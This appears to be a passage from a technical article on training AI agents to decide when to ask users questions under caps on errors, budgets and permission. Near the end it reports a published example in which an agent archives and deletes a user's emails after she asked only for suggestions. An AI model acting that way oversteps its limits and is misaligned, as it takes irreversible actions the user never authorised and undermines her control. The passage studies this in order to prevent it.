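This is the one-step rule, with 1/λ as the question cost. The remaining step is to adjust λ until the policy just meets the cap. A very low price produces no questions. As λ rises past 0.01, the agent starts asking about dangerous tasks, past 0.25 about ambiguous ones, and past 10 about routine ones. The price that goes with a cap therefore depends on which tasks the agent would ask about next:

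| Cap on expected loss | Tasks that the next question would concern | Loss removed by one question | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 to 568 | Dangerous | 100 | 0.01 |
| 8 to 68 | Ambiguous | 4 | 0.25 |
| 0 to 8 | Routine | 0.1 | 10 |

At a cap of 50, the multiplier is 0.25. Economists call this a shadow price, which here is the number of extra questions the agent must ask for each unit the cap is tightened. Tightening the cap from 50 to 46 takes one more question, and loosening it to 54 saves one. If the cap were 600, the agent would meet it without asking anything, so the multiplier would be zero.

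The Lagrangian also shows that no policy that respects the cap can use fewer than 9.5 questions. Such a policy has a loss of at most 50, so the second term of L is zero or negative, and L is no larger than the policy's number of questions. For a given λ, the smallest value of L over all policies is therefore a lower bound on the questions needed. This bound is 5 + 0.1 × (68 − 50) = 6.8 at λ = 0.1 and 5 + 0.25 × 18 = 9.5 at λ = 0.25, and it falls again for larger λ. The dual problem is to find the λ that gives the highest bound. The duality gap is the difference between that bound and the fewest questions achievable, and it is zero here.

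The multiplier can show that a cap is badly chosen. In the original example, each question took one minute of the user's time, and so did each unit of loss. At a cap of 50, one more question would take a minute and save four, so the cap is too loose for this user. Questions and mistakes together take 59.5 minutes at this cap, compared with 28 under the one-step rule. If the developer knows the exchange rate between questions and loss, the one-step rule is better than any cap. If not, the developer can use the multiplier to restate the cap as a preference that the user can accept or reject, in this case that they would rather lose four minutes to mistakes than answer another question.

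The multiplier λ rises as the limit tightens, often steeply. Charalampakos and colleagues consider a case where the small model's confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and is accurate, so that an answer given with 70% confidence is wrong 30% of the time. If a call to the larger model costs 1 and its answers are always right, their formula implies that capping errors at 8% requires passing on 60% of queries. A 2% cap requires 80%, and a 0.5% cap requires 90%. The multiplier doubles at each step, from 2.5 to 5 to 10 calls per error avoided. When the larger model can also be wrong, the small model should pass on a query if its chance of error exceeds the larger model's by more than the cost of a call divided by λ. *CAPTURE* uses the same rule for asking a person, but replaces that ratio with its penalty for asking.

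In a longer task, an answer can affect many later decisions, so the agent cannot treat each question separately. The Lagrangian still gives a single reward for each step, which is the ordinary reward minus each constrained quantity times its Lagrange multiplier. This makes the problem an ordinary Markov decision process, which standard training methods can handle.

### Ties and coin flips

With a weight of exactly 0.25 on loss, asking about an ambiguous task adds 1 to the total the agent minimizes, and going ahead adds 0.25 × 4 = 1, so the agent is indifferent. With a slightly lower weight, it asks only about the five dangerous tasks, and the loss of 68 exceeds the cap. With a slightly higher weight, it also asks about all 15 ambiguous tasks, for a total of 20 questions and a loss of 8, far below the cap. A fixed weight can produce an average of 9.5 questions only if the agent breaks the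 tie at random, asking about each ambiguous task with a probability of 30%.

Randomising works because, as Charalampakos and colleagues show, choosing at random between two policies gives an average cost and error rate on the straight line between theirs. An office agent that asks 20 questions in 30% of batches and five in the rest averages 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 5 = 9.5 questions and a loss of 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 68 = 50. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that with M constraints, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a policy that never randomises. With a single cap, the office agent therefore has to randomise for only one kind of task.

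Users may still object that the agent asked about one booking and guessed at an identical one. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) notes that random choices are hard to get accepted in many applications because they raise problems of accountability, reproducibility and explanation. It also proves that checking whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large problems.

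The agent can avoid the coin flip in two practical ways. It can keep count and ask about the first five ambiguous tasks, which takes ten questions, only half a question more than the coin flip, and gives a loss of 48. It can also use differences between tasks. If the chance of error on ambiguous tasks ranged from 20% to 60% instead of always being 40%, the agent could ask about the most doubtful ones, and a small change in price would add or remove only a few questions. The jump from 5 questions to 20 is therefore a danger mainly when many tasks look alike to the agent. For problems with continuous states and actions, *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) proves that there is no duality gap even among policies that never randomise.

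### Why severe harm needs its own limit

Developers often measure quality by an error rate because they then don't have to assign a loss to every mistake. If the office agent never asks, it makes an average of 8.1 errors per 100 tasks: 1.6 on routine tasks, 6 on ambiguous ones and 0.5 on dangerous ones. If the developer caps the error rate at 3%, the agent has to prevent 5.1 of these errors. Asking about an ambiguous task prevents 0.4 of an error and asking about a dangerous task prevents only 0.1, so the policy that meets the cap with the fewest questions asks about 5.1 ÷ 0.4 = 12.75 ambiguous tasks and no dangerous ones.

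| Limit | Ambiguous tasks asked about | Dangerous tasks asked about | Questions | Errors | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss of at most 50 | 4.5 | 5 | 9.5 | 5.8 | 50 |
| Error rate of at most 3% | 12.75 | 0 | 12.75 | 3 | 517 |
| Error rate of at most 3%, and a question before every dangerous task | 11.5 | 5 | 16.5 | 3 | 22 |

The policy in the second row makes about half as many errors as the one in the first but causes ten times the loss. Dangerous tasks account for 500 units of that loss, and the policy has a 41% chance of wiping at least one drive. Requiring a question before every dangerous task prevents half an error on average. That leaves 4.6 errors to prevent on the ambiguous tasks, which takes 4.6 ÷ 0.4 = 11.5 questions. The total number of questions rises by only 3.75, to 16.5, and the expected loss falls from 517 to 22.

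Charalampakos and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the best policy for an open-ended task passes on every query below a single confidence threshold. The policy depends only on confidence because their cap counts every error equally, which may be reasonable for a model that answers quiz questions. An agent that can delete files would, under the same policy, ask about a flight when its confidence is below the threshold but guess which drive to erase when its confidence is above it, even though the second error would do more harm.

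Capping the expected loss instead of the error rate solves much of the problem, but it still lets low losses on ordinary tasks offset dangerous risks. Suppose the cap is 50 and a quiet week brings only eight ambiguous tasks. If the agent asks only about the dangerous tasks, the expected loss is 40, which is 10 below the cap. An agent that minimises questions will use up that 10 by skipping one in every 50 questions about dangerous tasks. The cap's effect also depends on the loss the developer assigns to a wiped drive. If the developer enters 5 instead of 1,000, the agent can meet a cap of 50 according to that figure with about five questions, all about ambiguous tasks, while the true expected loss is about 548.

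A separate safety limit needs no such figure. The developer only has to say which outcomes count as severe and how likely they are allowed to be. Tang and colleagues set a level of loss that counts as severe and exclude any action whose chance of exceeding it, given the agent's current beliefs, is above a set tolerance. The agent cannot make up for a breach of this limit by performing well elsewhere. However, the limit relies on the agent's own probability estimate, so it will not stop an agent that wrongly believes a deletion is safe. A simple rule, such as always asking before permanent deletion, avoids relying on that estimate, but it requires the agent to ask even when the deletion is obviously harmless.

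### On average, with high probability, or on every run

"Keep the loss to 50" can mean at least three things, and the cost in questions varies enormously. If the errors on different tasks are independent, the figures for the office agent are:

| Meaning of the limit | Questions per batch of 100 tasks |
|---|---|
| The loss is at most 50 on average | 9.5 |
| The loss is at most 50 in at least 95% of batches | 15 |
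| The loss is never above 50 | 90 |

Under a policy that meets the average limit, the loss exceeds 50 in about 43% of batches, because the limit doesn't restrict how much the loss varies around the average. If the agent asks about all five dangerous tasks and ten ambiguous ones, the loss exceeds 50 in about 3% of batches. Asking about one fewer ambiguous task raises this to about 7%, so an agent that asks a fixed number of questions needs at least 15 to meet a 5% limit. To guarantee that the loss never exceeds 50, the agent has to allow for every unchecked task going wrong, however unlikely that is. It can then leave only ten routine tasks unchecked, at a loss of 5 each, and has to ask about the other 90.

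A toy problem in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows that a limit on average damage can still allow large damage in individual runs. At each step, the agent either continues, which brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, or stops. If average damage may not exceed 5, one optimal policy is to continue with probability 5/6 at each step. That policy does no damage in 17% of runs and more than 10 units in 13%. If damage may not exceed 5 in any run, the optimal policy is to continue five times and then stop. This policy also meets the average limit and earns the same average reward, but an agent subject only to the average limit has no reason to prefer it.

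Average limits are nevertheless among the most popular, according to Wachi and colleagues, partly because expected costs add up over steps as rewards do, which makes the Lagrangian easy to use. Limits on the probability that anything goes wrong during a run are much harder to handle directly. Researchers often replace them with a stricter average limit, since the probability of at least one bad event cannot exceed the expected number of bad events. For example, an agent that wipes 0.01 drives per batch on average has at most a 1% chance of wiping any in a given batch. The average limit can be stricter than necessary when bad events come in clusters. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on humanoid and flying robots, likewise notes that an average limit can imply a probabilistic one but is not equivalent to it.

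It also matters whether a probability limit applies to each action or to the whole run. Tang and colleagues apply their severe-loss limit to each action. An agent that takes 100 actions, each with an independent 1% chance of severe harm, meets a 1% limit on each action but has a 63% chance of causing severe harm during the run. To keep the chance for the whole run to 1%, the limit for each action would have to be about 0.01%.

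Software can enforce a limit on every run if the limit concerns the agent's own actions. For example, it can block an eleventh question or a deletion that the user has not authorised. In their training problem, Zhao and colleagues limit each cost on average, but they also end a run as soon as it exhausts any budget. Software cannot guarantee that a guess about a flight is right, so ordinary quality is better suited to an average limit, or to a probabilistic one if a bad batch would be hard to tolerate.

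### Whether a constraint is only a penalty

Instead of setting limits, a developer could subtract a weighted penalty for each cost from the reward. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that, for limits on averages, the duality gap is zero and varying the penalty weights traces out the same best trade-offs as varying the limits. The proof assumes that rewards and costs are bounded and that at least one policy meets every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition). If the policy is a neural network, a developer can make the gap as small as desired by using a network that approximates policies well enough.

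Some penalties are therefore equivalent to constraints. *Small RL Controller, Large Language Model* (2026) trains a small program to decide how many answers a language model should generate before settling on one. The paper subtracts fixed penalties for the number of answers and the number of rounds, and shows that the resulting objective is the Lagrangian of a problem with a limit on each.

But a fixed price and a fixed limit have different effects when the tasks change. At a price of 0.2, the office agent asks about the five dangerous tasks and has an expected loss of 68. If 15 more ambiguous tasks arrive, the agent still asks only those five questions, and the expected loss rises to 128. A limit of 68 on expected loss would have produced the same policy at first, but 15 more questions after the change. Paternain and colleagues also point out that specifying the limit is often much simpler,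 because the relation between prices and results is complicated.

Even the correct weights on the constraints may not identify the correct policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two outer regions, and otherwise as much time as possible in a central one. It cannot stay in the centre for two steps in a row. The best policy is to flip a coin at every step, which divides its time equally between the three regions. An unconstrained version would replace the two requirements with a reward for each step in an outer region, and give a reward of 1 for each step in the centre. If both outer rewards are below 1, the robot spends half its time in the centre and fails at least one requirement. If either is above 1, the robot stays permanently in the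 region with the higher reward. If both are exactly 1, every policy gets the same reward, so the rewards cannot distinguish the right policy from the others.

The duality gap in this example is zero, but that guarantees only that the right price gives the right total. The office agent has the same difficulty at a price of 0.25, where asking 5, 9.5 or 20 questions gives the same value of L. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues address this by adjusting the prices while the agent works, raising them after a shortfall and lowering them after a surplus. They prove that this method meets the limits in the long run, even if none of the policies used along the way does. With this method, the office agent would switch between asking 5 and 20 questions per batch, asking 20 in about 30% of batches. Users might still be dissatisfied if they receive no questions about their flights one week and 15 the next,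 even if the average is correct.

In other cases there is a duality gap, and the equivalence between multipliers and limits fails completely. If the office agent may not randomise or keep count, it must treat all ambiguous tasks alike and needs 20 questions to meet the loss cap of 50. The best Lagrangian bound is still 9.5, so the gap is 10.5 questions. The theorem also doesn't cover a limit on the chance that a batch's loss exceeds 50, unless the state includes a running total of the loss.

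Absolute prohibitions fail Slater's condition, because no policy can have fewer than zero violations. A finite penalty may still be enough in a simple case. If the chance of error is 10%, the agent will ask every time when the penalty for wiping a drive is more than ten times the penalty for asking a question. But if the chance is 0.01%, the penalty has to be more than 10,000 times as large, and if the chance can be arbitrarily small, no finite penalty is always enough. Tang and colleagues therefore remove unauthorised actions from the agent's options instead of penalising them, since a large enough benefit could outweigh any penalty. For the limits that they do enforce through penalties, they warn that if duality or feasibility fails, the result is only a candidate policy, and the developer has to check separately whether it meets those limits.

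## Training an agent to meet the constraints

A developer who caps an agent's error rate rarely knows which multiplier will make the agent meet the cap. Training can find it by trial and error, raising the multiplier when the error rate is above the cap and lowering it when the rate is below.

### One training round

Suppose the goal is to ask as few questions as possible with an error rate of at most 3%. Each round of training then has five steps:

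1. Sample a batch of tasks, some of which lack information that the agent needs.
2. Run the agent several times on each task, with a second language model playing the user. This simulated user has the missing information and answers the agent's questions.
3. Record whether each attempt succeeded, how many questions the agent asked, and whether it broke any other limit.
4. Score the attempts, and update the policy to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.
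5. Compare the error rate with the cap, and adjust the multiplier λ.

An attempt scores −1 for each question and −λ if the result is wrong, which is the Lagrangian for a single attempt without its constant term. Group relative policy optimisation, a common training method, compares each attempt's score with the average for the same task. Suppose λ is 2 and the agent tries to book the same flight ten times. Five attempts ask about the departure time and score −1 each. The other five guess, and two of them are wrong, so the guesses average −0.8. Because asking scored slightly worse, the update makes the agent a little less likely to ask. If λ were 3, the guesses would average −1.2, and the update would make the agent more likely to ask.

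The rule for the multiplier is

new λ = old λ + step size × (measured error rate − cap)

with zero as the minimum, since a negative price would reward errors. If the batch has an error rate of 5% and the step size is 10, λ rises by 10 × (0.05 − 0.03) = 0.2. An increase from 2 to 2.2 lowers the chance of error at which a question becomes worthwhile from 50% to about 45%. Each additional limit gets its own multiplier.

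The measured error rate is noisy. If the true rate is 3%, the rate in a batch of 100 independent attempts typically differs from it by about 1.7 percentage points, which moves λ by 0.17, almost as much as the correction above. Rare harms are even harder to measure. If the limit on severe harm is 0.1% of attempts but the agent causes it in 1%, more than a third of such batches will contain no severe harm, and the multiplier will fall after each of them. The developer can include additional dangerous tasks in training, or enforce the limit in software.

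The multiplier can also overshoot. Suppose the office agent switched to the best policy for the current λ after every round. λ starts at zero, so the agent asks nothing and makes errors on 8.1% of tasks, which raises λ by 0.51 per round. After five rounds λ passes 2.5, and the agent starts asking about all 15 ambiguous tasks. Its error rate drops to 2.1%, and λ falls by 0.09 per round until it goes below 2.5 and the agent stops asking again. Over many rounds, the agent averages 12.75 questions and a 3% error rate, as intended. But the developer has to deploy the policy from one round, which asks either 15 questions or none. Real models change more gradually, which makes the swings smaller but delays the response to each change in λ. It is therefore safer to save several late versions and deploy one that meets the cap on fresh tasks.

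### A learned price for tokens

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, used this kind of loop to shorten the answers of reasoning models. They set a budget for the average number of tokens per answer and raised the penalty on length whenever a batch exceeded it. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, a 1.5-billion-parameter model used 52% fewer tokens on four mathematics benchmarks, and its average score fell from 51.1% to 50.3%. A method with a fixed length penalty scored 47.2% and used a third more tokens than LACONIC.

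The simplest version of the loop penalized every token, which pushed the model towards extremely short answers, so Liu and colleagues penalized only tokens beyond the budget. The same change might help with questions, because a penalty on every question discourages even the first one, which is often the most useful. The drawback is that an agent then has no reason to save questions within its allowance. Liu and colleagues also prove that penalizing only the excess lowers the success rate by at most the budget divided by the maximum length. That bound is about 50 percentage points in this experiment, so the measured results are more reassuring about the success rate than the theorem is.

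The trained model averaged 2,462 tokens per answer on the benchmarks, 23% over the budget. It averaged 1,556 on one benchmark and 3,976 on another. The budget applied to the average over the training tasks, which changes with the mix of tasks. Likewise, an agent that meets a 3% error cap in training may exceed it when users give it harder tasks.

### Agents that can see their budget

In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained agents that see their total budget at the start of a task and the remaining budget after every step. The agents, Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, worked in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, with budgets for tokens, tool calls or steps, and in a simple grid world with a budget for turns. Seeing the budget was not enough without training. Before this training,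 the larger model completed 37% of AppWorld tasks within a budget of 36 steps, and the smaller one completed 19%.

The study compared ten rewards that depend on the budget. At each budget, it measured the share of tasks that each agent solved without overspending and compared this with the best result for that budget. Seven of the ten show the main differences:

| What happens when an attempt exceeds the budget | Average gap to the best result (percentage points) | How often this reward was best |
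|---|---|---|
| Learned price plus a graded penalty | 2.9 | 11% |
| Zero reward, even for success | 3.3 | 12% |
| Graded penalty that levels off | 3.8 | 20% |
| Reward of −1, even for success | 6.0 | 16% |
| Learned price alone | 7.5 | 3% |
| Hard cut-off | 7.6 | 7% |
| Graded penalty that rises in a straight line to a maximum | 14.0 | 3% |

A hard cut-off stops the attempt at the limit, so the agent never learns from what it would have done next. Letting the attempt continue but giving it zero reward cut the average gap by more than half. A developer who plans to limit a deployed agent to ten questions might therefore do better to allow an eleventh in training and withhold the reward.

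The fixed reward of −1 generally kept agents within budget most often, but it also means that a failure within the budget scores higher than a success over it. With a budget on questions, an agent would therefore learn to guess once it had used them up.

The learned penalty did poorly by itself, possibly because of how training compares attempts. If all eight attempts at a task exceed the budget, they all receive the same penalty, so it does not favour any of them. A penalty that grows with the excess still distinguishes a small excess from a large one. Penalising errors causes a similar problem with worse consequences. If every attempt at a task is wrong, the scores differ only by the number of questions, and the update favours the attempts that asked the fewest. The agent then learns to ask less on the tasks it cannot do. To prevent this, the developer can discard groups of attempts that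 are all wrong or give credit for partial progress.

The learned penalty also rose faster than it fell. The target was for at most 5% of attempts to exceed the budget. For the larger model, the penalty rose by 0.057 after a batch in which every attempt exceeded the budget, but fell by only 0.003 after a batch in which none did. Once it reached its maximum of 1, it could fall by at most 0.36 over the 120 updates in the training run.

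### Why each budget needs its own limit

Lamb and colleagues learned a separate penalty for each interruption budget because a single limit across all budgets lets an agent exceed tight budgets often and compensate by staying within generous ones. For example, if six budgets are equally common and at most 5% of all attempts may exceed their budget, an agent can meet the limit by exceeding the tightest budget in 30% of attempts and never exceeding the others. The agent would then most often ignore the wishes of people who asked for the fewest interruptions.

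The same argument applies to error caps pooled across customers or kinds of task. But separate limits need more data. The larger model made 64 attempts per update, or about 11 for each of its six budgets, which is very few for estimating a 5% rate.

Separate penalties did not guarantee the target either. Lamb and colleagues capped the penalties so that a success over budget never scored below a failure within it, and they warn that a strict budget still needs a cut-off when the agent is in use. A cap makes sense when exceeding the limit only wastes tokens. But if the limit is on errors, an agent whose penalty λ is capped at 10 gains nothing by asking when its chance of error is below 10%.

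These experiments are weak evidence that learned penalties help. The best reward beat the simple rule of rewarding only success within the budget by just 0.4 percentage points, and most comparisons used one training run per reward. The experiments are better evidence that agents can learn to work within a visible budget, since the stronger rewards also worked at budgets not seen in training and on a separate set of personal-assistant tasks.

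None of the budgets covered questions to people. The training methods would work for questions too, because the formulas apply to anything that can be counted, but the ranking of rewards might change. A tool responds the same way at any time, whereas the burden of a question depends on when the person receives it, and its value depends on how well they answer.

With a budget of ten steps, three of the trained agents made about 1.9 tool calls per step, compared with 1.5 or 1.6 when they had 32 steps. A budget for messages would probably have a similar side effect, encouraging agents to put more questions into each message, so the budget should count questions instead.

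### Searching for the price before training

*Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained agents to request help within a fixed budget. The agents carried out vague instructions in a simulated house where people could move the objects. Help came from a stronger model or a search procedure, not from a person. An agent received a reward of 1 for success and a penalty of r for each request.

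Choosing r by hand tends to give a value that is too low or too high. If r is too low, the benefit of help exceeds it at almost every difficult step, and the agent exhausts its budget early. If r is too high, the benefit never exceeds it, and the agent never asks. The range in between can be narrow, as with the office agent's jump from 5 questions to 20. Each correction to r also normally requires training and testing another agent.

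Min and colleagues avoid this by finding r before they train the agent that decides when to ask:

1. They run the original agent on the training tasks and trigger help at random, at rates from 0% to 100%. This produces a table of how each situation tends to develop with and without help. A separate model learns to estimate the chance of success from each situation.
2. For a candidate value of r, they calculate the best choice in every recorded situation and the number of requests that would result. Asking is best when the extra chance of success exceeds r times the extra requests.
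3. They raise r if the expected number of requests is over the budget, lower it if the number is under, and repeat the calculation. This takes minutes and needs no new attempts at the tasks.
4. They train a language model to imitate the resulting choices.

On the harder of two kinds of task, with a stronger model providing the help, the results were:

| When the agent gets help | Success | Requests per task |
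|---|---|---|
| Never | 30.0% | 0 |
| When success looks unlikely | 42.5% | 1.0 |
| At random | 47.5% | 1.1 |
| At the times the method selects | 62.5% | 1.0 |
| At every step | 67.5% | 7.8 |

With only 40 test tasks, the difference between the last two rows is two tasks, and the method's lead over random help is six.

Asking for help whenever success looked unlikely did worse than asking at random because it didn't account for what would happen after the help. Help improved the situation briefly, but then the original agent took over and got stuck again, and the low estimate of success triggered another request. Deciding one step at a time can therefore waste a budget even if the estimates are good.

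The method did not keep exactly to its budgets. In five of the six settings tested with this kind of help, the agent made more requests than the calculation predicted, and in one it made 2.2 requests instead of 1.1. A developer should therefore aim below the real budget and check the result on new tasks. Collecting the table also takes tens of thousands of requests for help, given 1,000 training tasks and three repetitions at each rate. That is far more than most people would answer, so applying the method to human help would still require a simulated person.

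### A question counter

*Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025) limits questions by adding the number remaining to the agent's state, rather than relying on a penalty for each question. Each question reduces this number by one, and at zero the agent can no longer ask. This enforces the limit in every run and lets the agent plan how to use its questions.

Suppose the office agent has one question left and is about to guess a departure time. Asking would save 4 units of loss. But if there is a 10% chance that a dangerous task will come up later, where asking would save 100 units, keeping the question saves an expected 0.1 × 100 = 10 units, so the agent should guess. With five questions left, it should ask. The counter in effect sets a threshold for asking that rises as questions run out.

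An agent limited only by a counter has no reason to leave questions unused, so Asmar and Kochenderfer also propose a fixed penalty per question. They tested planning agents in small simulated games, including one where the agent chases a moving target. Allowing one question per round improved results modestly.

The main danger is that the agent's counter of remaining requests reaches zero just before a dangerous task. Either the agent needs a safe option other than asking, such as leaving the task undone, or requests for permission should not reduce the counter.

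### Prices fixed in advance

*Ask4Help* (Singh, Weihs and colleagues, 2022) is an early example of training with fixed penalties. A small added policy decides at each step whether an existing robot agent or an expert should act. In the object-finding task, the penalty is 10 for failure, 1 for the first request, and 0.01 for each step the expert takes. Twenty steps of help therefore add a penalty of 1.2 and are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of success by more than 12 percentage points. With the expert taking 13% of the steps, success rose from 52% to 86%.

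Singh and colleagues also trained a single policy under a range of penalties, so that a user could choose a penalty later without retraining. The user still has to work out which penalty produces an acceptable number of requests.

*Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* introduced Ask-to-Act, a task in which a simulated robot must fetch a particular object, such as one of several cups. The agent is rewarded for success, completed subgoals and useful questions. It receives a small penalty for each step, as well as the fixed penalty for exceeding the question limit. A language model with full information about the house determines in advance which questions would be useful. In new scenes, the trained agent succeeded 90% of the time. Without the reward for useful questions, it succeeded 35% of the time, and an agent rewarded only for final success and speed never succeeded.

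The penalty did not keep the agent within the allowance. Under the tightest allowance, which was the default, the agent asked 2.6 times as many questions as the task required. A learned penalty weight would have kept rising while the agent exceeded the allowance, though it might also have lowered the success rate.

Li and colleagues likewise fixed their weights in advance, but their method, CIGAsk, has separate rewards for when to ask and how to ask. The reward for when to ask uses labels that mark each query as ambiguous or clear. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query, loses 0.3 for not asking about one or for asking about a clear query, and gets no bonus for answering a clear query directly.

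The reward for a question's wording depends on how much the user's reply helps a frozen copy of the model, which training does not change, predict the correct answer. If the reply raises the probability of that answer from 20% to 80%, the gain is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) = 1.39, and the reward is 0.3 × 1.39 = 0.42. The reward for "Could you provide more context?" is small when the user just restates the query. "Which period are you asking about?" gets a larger reward because it prompts the user to give the missing year.

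| Added rewards | Ambiguous queries asked about | Clear queries asked about | Answer score after asking | Overall answer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.657 | 0.683 |
| How to ask | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.733 | 0.736 |
| When to ask | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.700 | 0.744 |
| Both | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.768 | 0.795 |

The reward for timing mostly changed how often the model asked, and the reward for wording improved its answers after asking. Neither controlled the number of needless questions. With the same weights, a model from the Gemma family asked questions on roughly 3.1% of clear queries, compared with 26% for the main model. This rate also did not change predictably with the weight on timing. At weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the main model's rate was roughly 17.5%, 26% and 18.8%. Each weight was run only once, so some of this variation may be due to chance.

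A constrained version would state the acceptable rate of needless questions directly. Suppose the developer allows questions about 10% of clear queries and uses a step size of 1. If the agent asked about 26% of them, the penalty for a needless question would rise by the excess, 0.16, from 0.30 to 0.46. That penalty would need its own weight. Li and colleagues used one weight for both the bonus and the penalties, so raising it also increased the incentive to ask about ambiguous queries.

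The methods divide as follows:

| Method | What it limits or prices | What sets the price | Constrained problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Average tokens | Adjustment during training | Yes, on average |
| Lamb and colleagues, two learned-price rewards | Share of attempts over each budget | Adjustment during training, up to a maximum | Yes, approximately |
| Min and colleagues | Average requests for help | Search before training | Yes, approximately |
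| Asmar and Kochenderfer | Questions in each run | A counter sets the limit, with a fixed cost per question | Yes, in every run |
| Lamb and colleagues, other rewards | Use of the budget | The developer, in advance | No, apart from the hard cut-off |
| Singh and colleagues | Failures and requests for help | The developer or user, in advance | No |
| *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* | Questions beyond an allowance | The developer, in advance | No |
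| Li and colleagues | Missed and needless questions | The developer, in advance | No |

All four constrained methods maximise performance while limiting a resource. The same kinds of algorithm could instead minimise questions under a cap on errors, but none of these experiments tried this.

### Simulated users

Training takes thousands of conversations, so developers usually rely on simulated users. The agent then learns to ask the questions that work on simulated users.

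A simulated user may answer too readily. If it responds to "Can you tell me more?" with everything it knows, the agent learns that vague questions are best. Li and colleagues tried to prevent this by instructing GPT-4o, which played the user, to answer only the point raised, push back on vague questions and keep replies under 20 words. The simulated user in Ask-to-Act says only yes or no, and the robot can ask only about an object's attributes, location or size. These limits rule out vague questions, but they also give the agent no practice with replies such as "the one I used yesterday".

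A simulated user may also answer more accurately than real users do. Suppose the office agent meets its 3% error cap in training by asking about 12.75 ambiguous tasks per batch of 100, and the simulated user is always right. If real users give a wrong or misleading answer 10% of the time, they add about 1.3 errors per batch, which raises the true error rate to 4.3%. The multiplier doesn't correct for this, because training never measures those errors.

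The quality of the simulated user affects how often agents learn to ask. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a 7-billion-parameter model as the simulated user, the results hardly changed. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the agent asked the user about 46% of ambiguous queries instead of 87%, and its overall answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.677. In a check of eight conversations, the 3-billion-parameter model gave an answer that matched its assigned intent only once. In one conversation, for example, the agent asked which expense the user meant, and the model named the wrong one.

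An agent can learn how much to trust the answers it gets. In the chasing game, Asmar and Kochenderfer gave agents an adviser that suggested moves at random. An agent that assumed the adviser was highly reliable asked 21.6 times per round and scored −15.0, worse than the −10.8 of an agent with no adviser. An agent that estimated the adviser's reliability from experience asked only 0.33 times per round and scored −11.3. With a good adviser, the same agent asked about three times per round and scored −7.1. Training language-model agents with simulated users who differ in reliability could give them a reason to learn the same skill, which they lack when the user is always right.

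Tests with people are still necessary. Singh and colleagues tried their agent with human experts and with a deliberately unreliable program, and report that it worked well with both. But their experts only had to choose the robot's next move, which is easier than explaining what they meant by a vague request.

Testing a finished agent takes far fewer human answers than training one, but distinguishing a true error rate of 4.3% from one of 3% still takes about a thousand tasks. If the agent fails, the developer may not have to retrain it. A policy trained under a range of multipliers, as Ask4Help was under a range of penalties, would let the developer raise the multiplier on errors until the agent meets the cap with real users.

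## Permission as a limit, not a price

Raising the multiplier on errors makes an agent more careful, but it does not give the agent authority. An agent can meet every cap on errors and still take actions nobody allowed. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user called Emily who asks an agent to suggest which messages in her work inbox she could archive or delete. The agent returns a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of emails. Emily finds that the deleted emails were promotions and the archived ones unimportant. The agent did well as measured by loss, but it archived and deleted messages when Emily had asked only for suggestions.

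### A prediction is not an agreement

An agent can predict from someone's habits, past choices or the tone of their messages that they would agree to an action, but it has their permission only if they give it. They give it for a particular action at a particular time, and can later withdraw it. Software outside the agent can look for a recorded "yes" before allowing an action, but it cannot check a prediction this way. Asking also lets the person refuse for reasons the agent never considered.

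Zhang and colleagues take their standard from the law of agency, in which one person (the principal) authorises another (the agent) to act for them. The agent's most basic duty is to stay within that authority, and they can breach it without causing harm. Responsibility also matters, since a professional may have to answer for whatever their agent does.

People do act on predicted agreement. A colleague who closes an open office window when it starts to rain doesn't ask first. This is partly because the stakes are low and the action is easy to undo, and partly because roles and instructions carry unstated authority. Someone who tells an agent to clean up a folder has presumably allowed it to open the folder. Working out what an instruction covers involves a prediction about what the person has already said, which is different from predicting how they would answer a question nobody has asked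 them.

### The permission record and the admissible set

Tang and colleagues build this distinction into the agent's decision problem by keeping the permission record outside the agent's belief. The belief covers what the user wants, how busy they are, and even how willing they would be to give permission. The record lists the actions the user has authorised, on which objects, for what purpose and until when. The two change by different rules:

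new belief ∝ fit between each state and the new evidence × probability of that state after the action

new record = K(old record, action, verified permission event)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and the agent then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Any evidence can change the belief, including an answer, a correction or a user undoing the agent's work. Only verified consent, changes of scope or withdrawals can change the record, and K is the fixed rule for applying them. If a user approves 20 deletions in a row, the agent may be 99% sure that they would approve the next one, but the record still covers only those 20. A remark such as "I'd probably be fine with that" doesn't change the record unless the system verifies it as consent.

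Together, the belief and the record determine the admissible set, which contains the actions the agent may consider at all:

admissible actions = actions that the record permits and for which P(loss > H) ≤ ε

The second condition is the limit on severe harm, with H as the level of loss that counts as severe and ε as the tolerance. An action has to pass both tests. For an office agent with H set at 500 minutes of the user's time and ε at 1%, some examples would be:

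| Action | Does the record permit it? | Chance of severe loss | Admissible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a thumbnail to the Trash | Yes | 0% | Yes |
| Permanently delete the thumbnail | No | 0% | No |
| Wipe the drive the user named, which may hold the only copy of some files | Yes | 10% | No |
| Ask "May I permanently delete this thumbnail?" | Yes | 0% | Yes |

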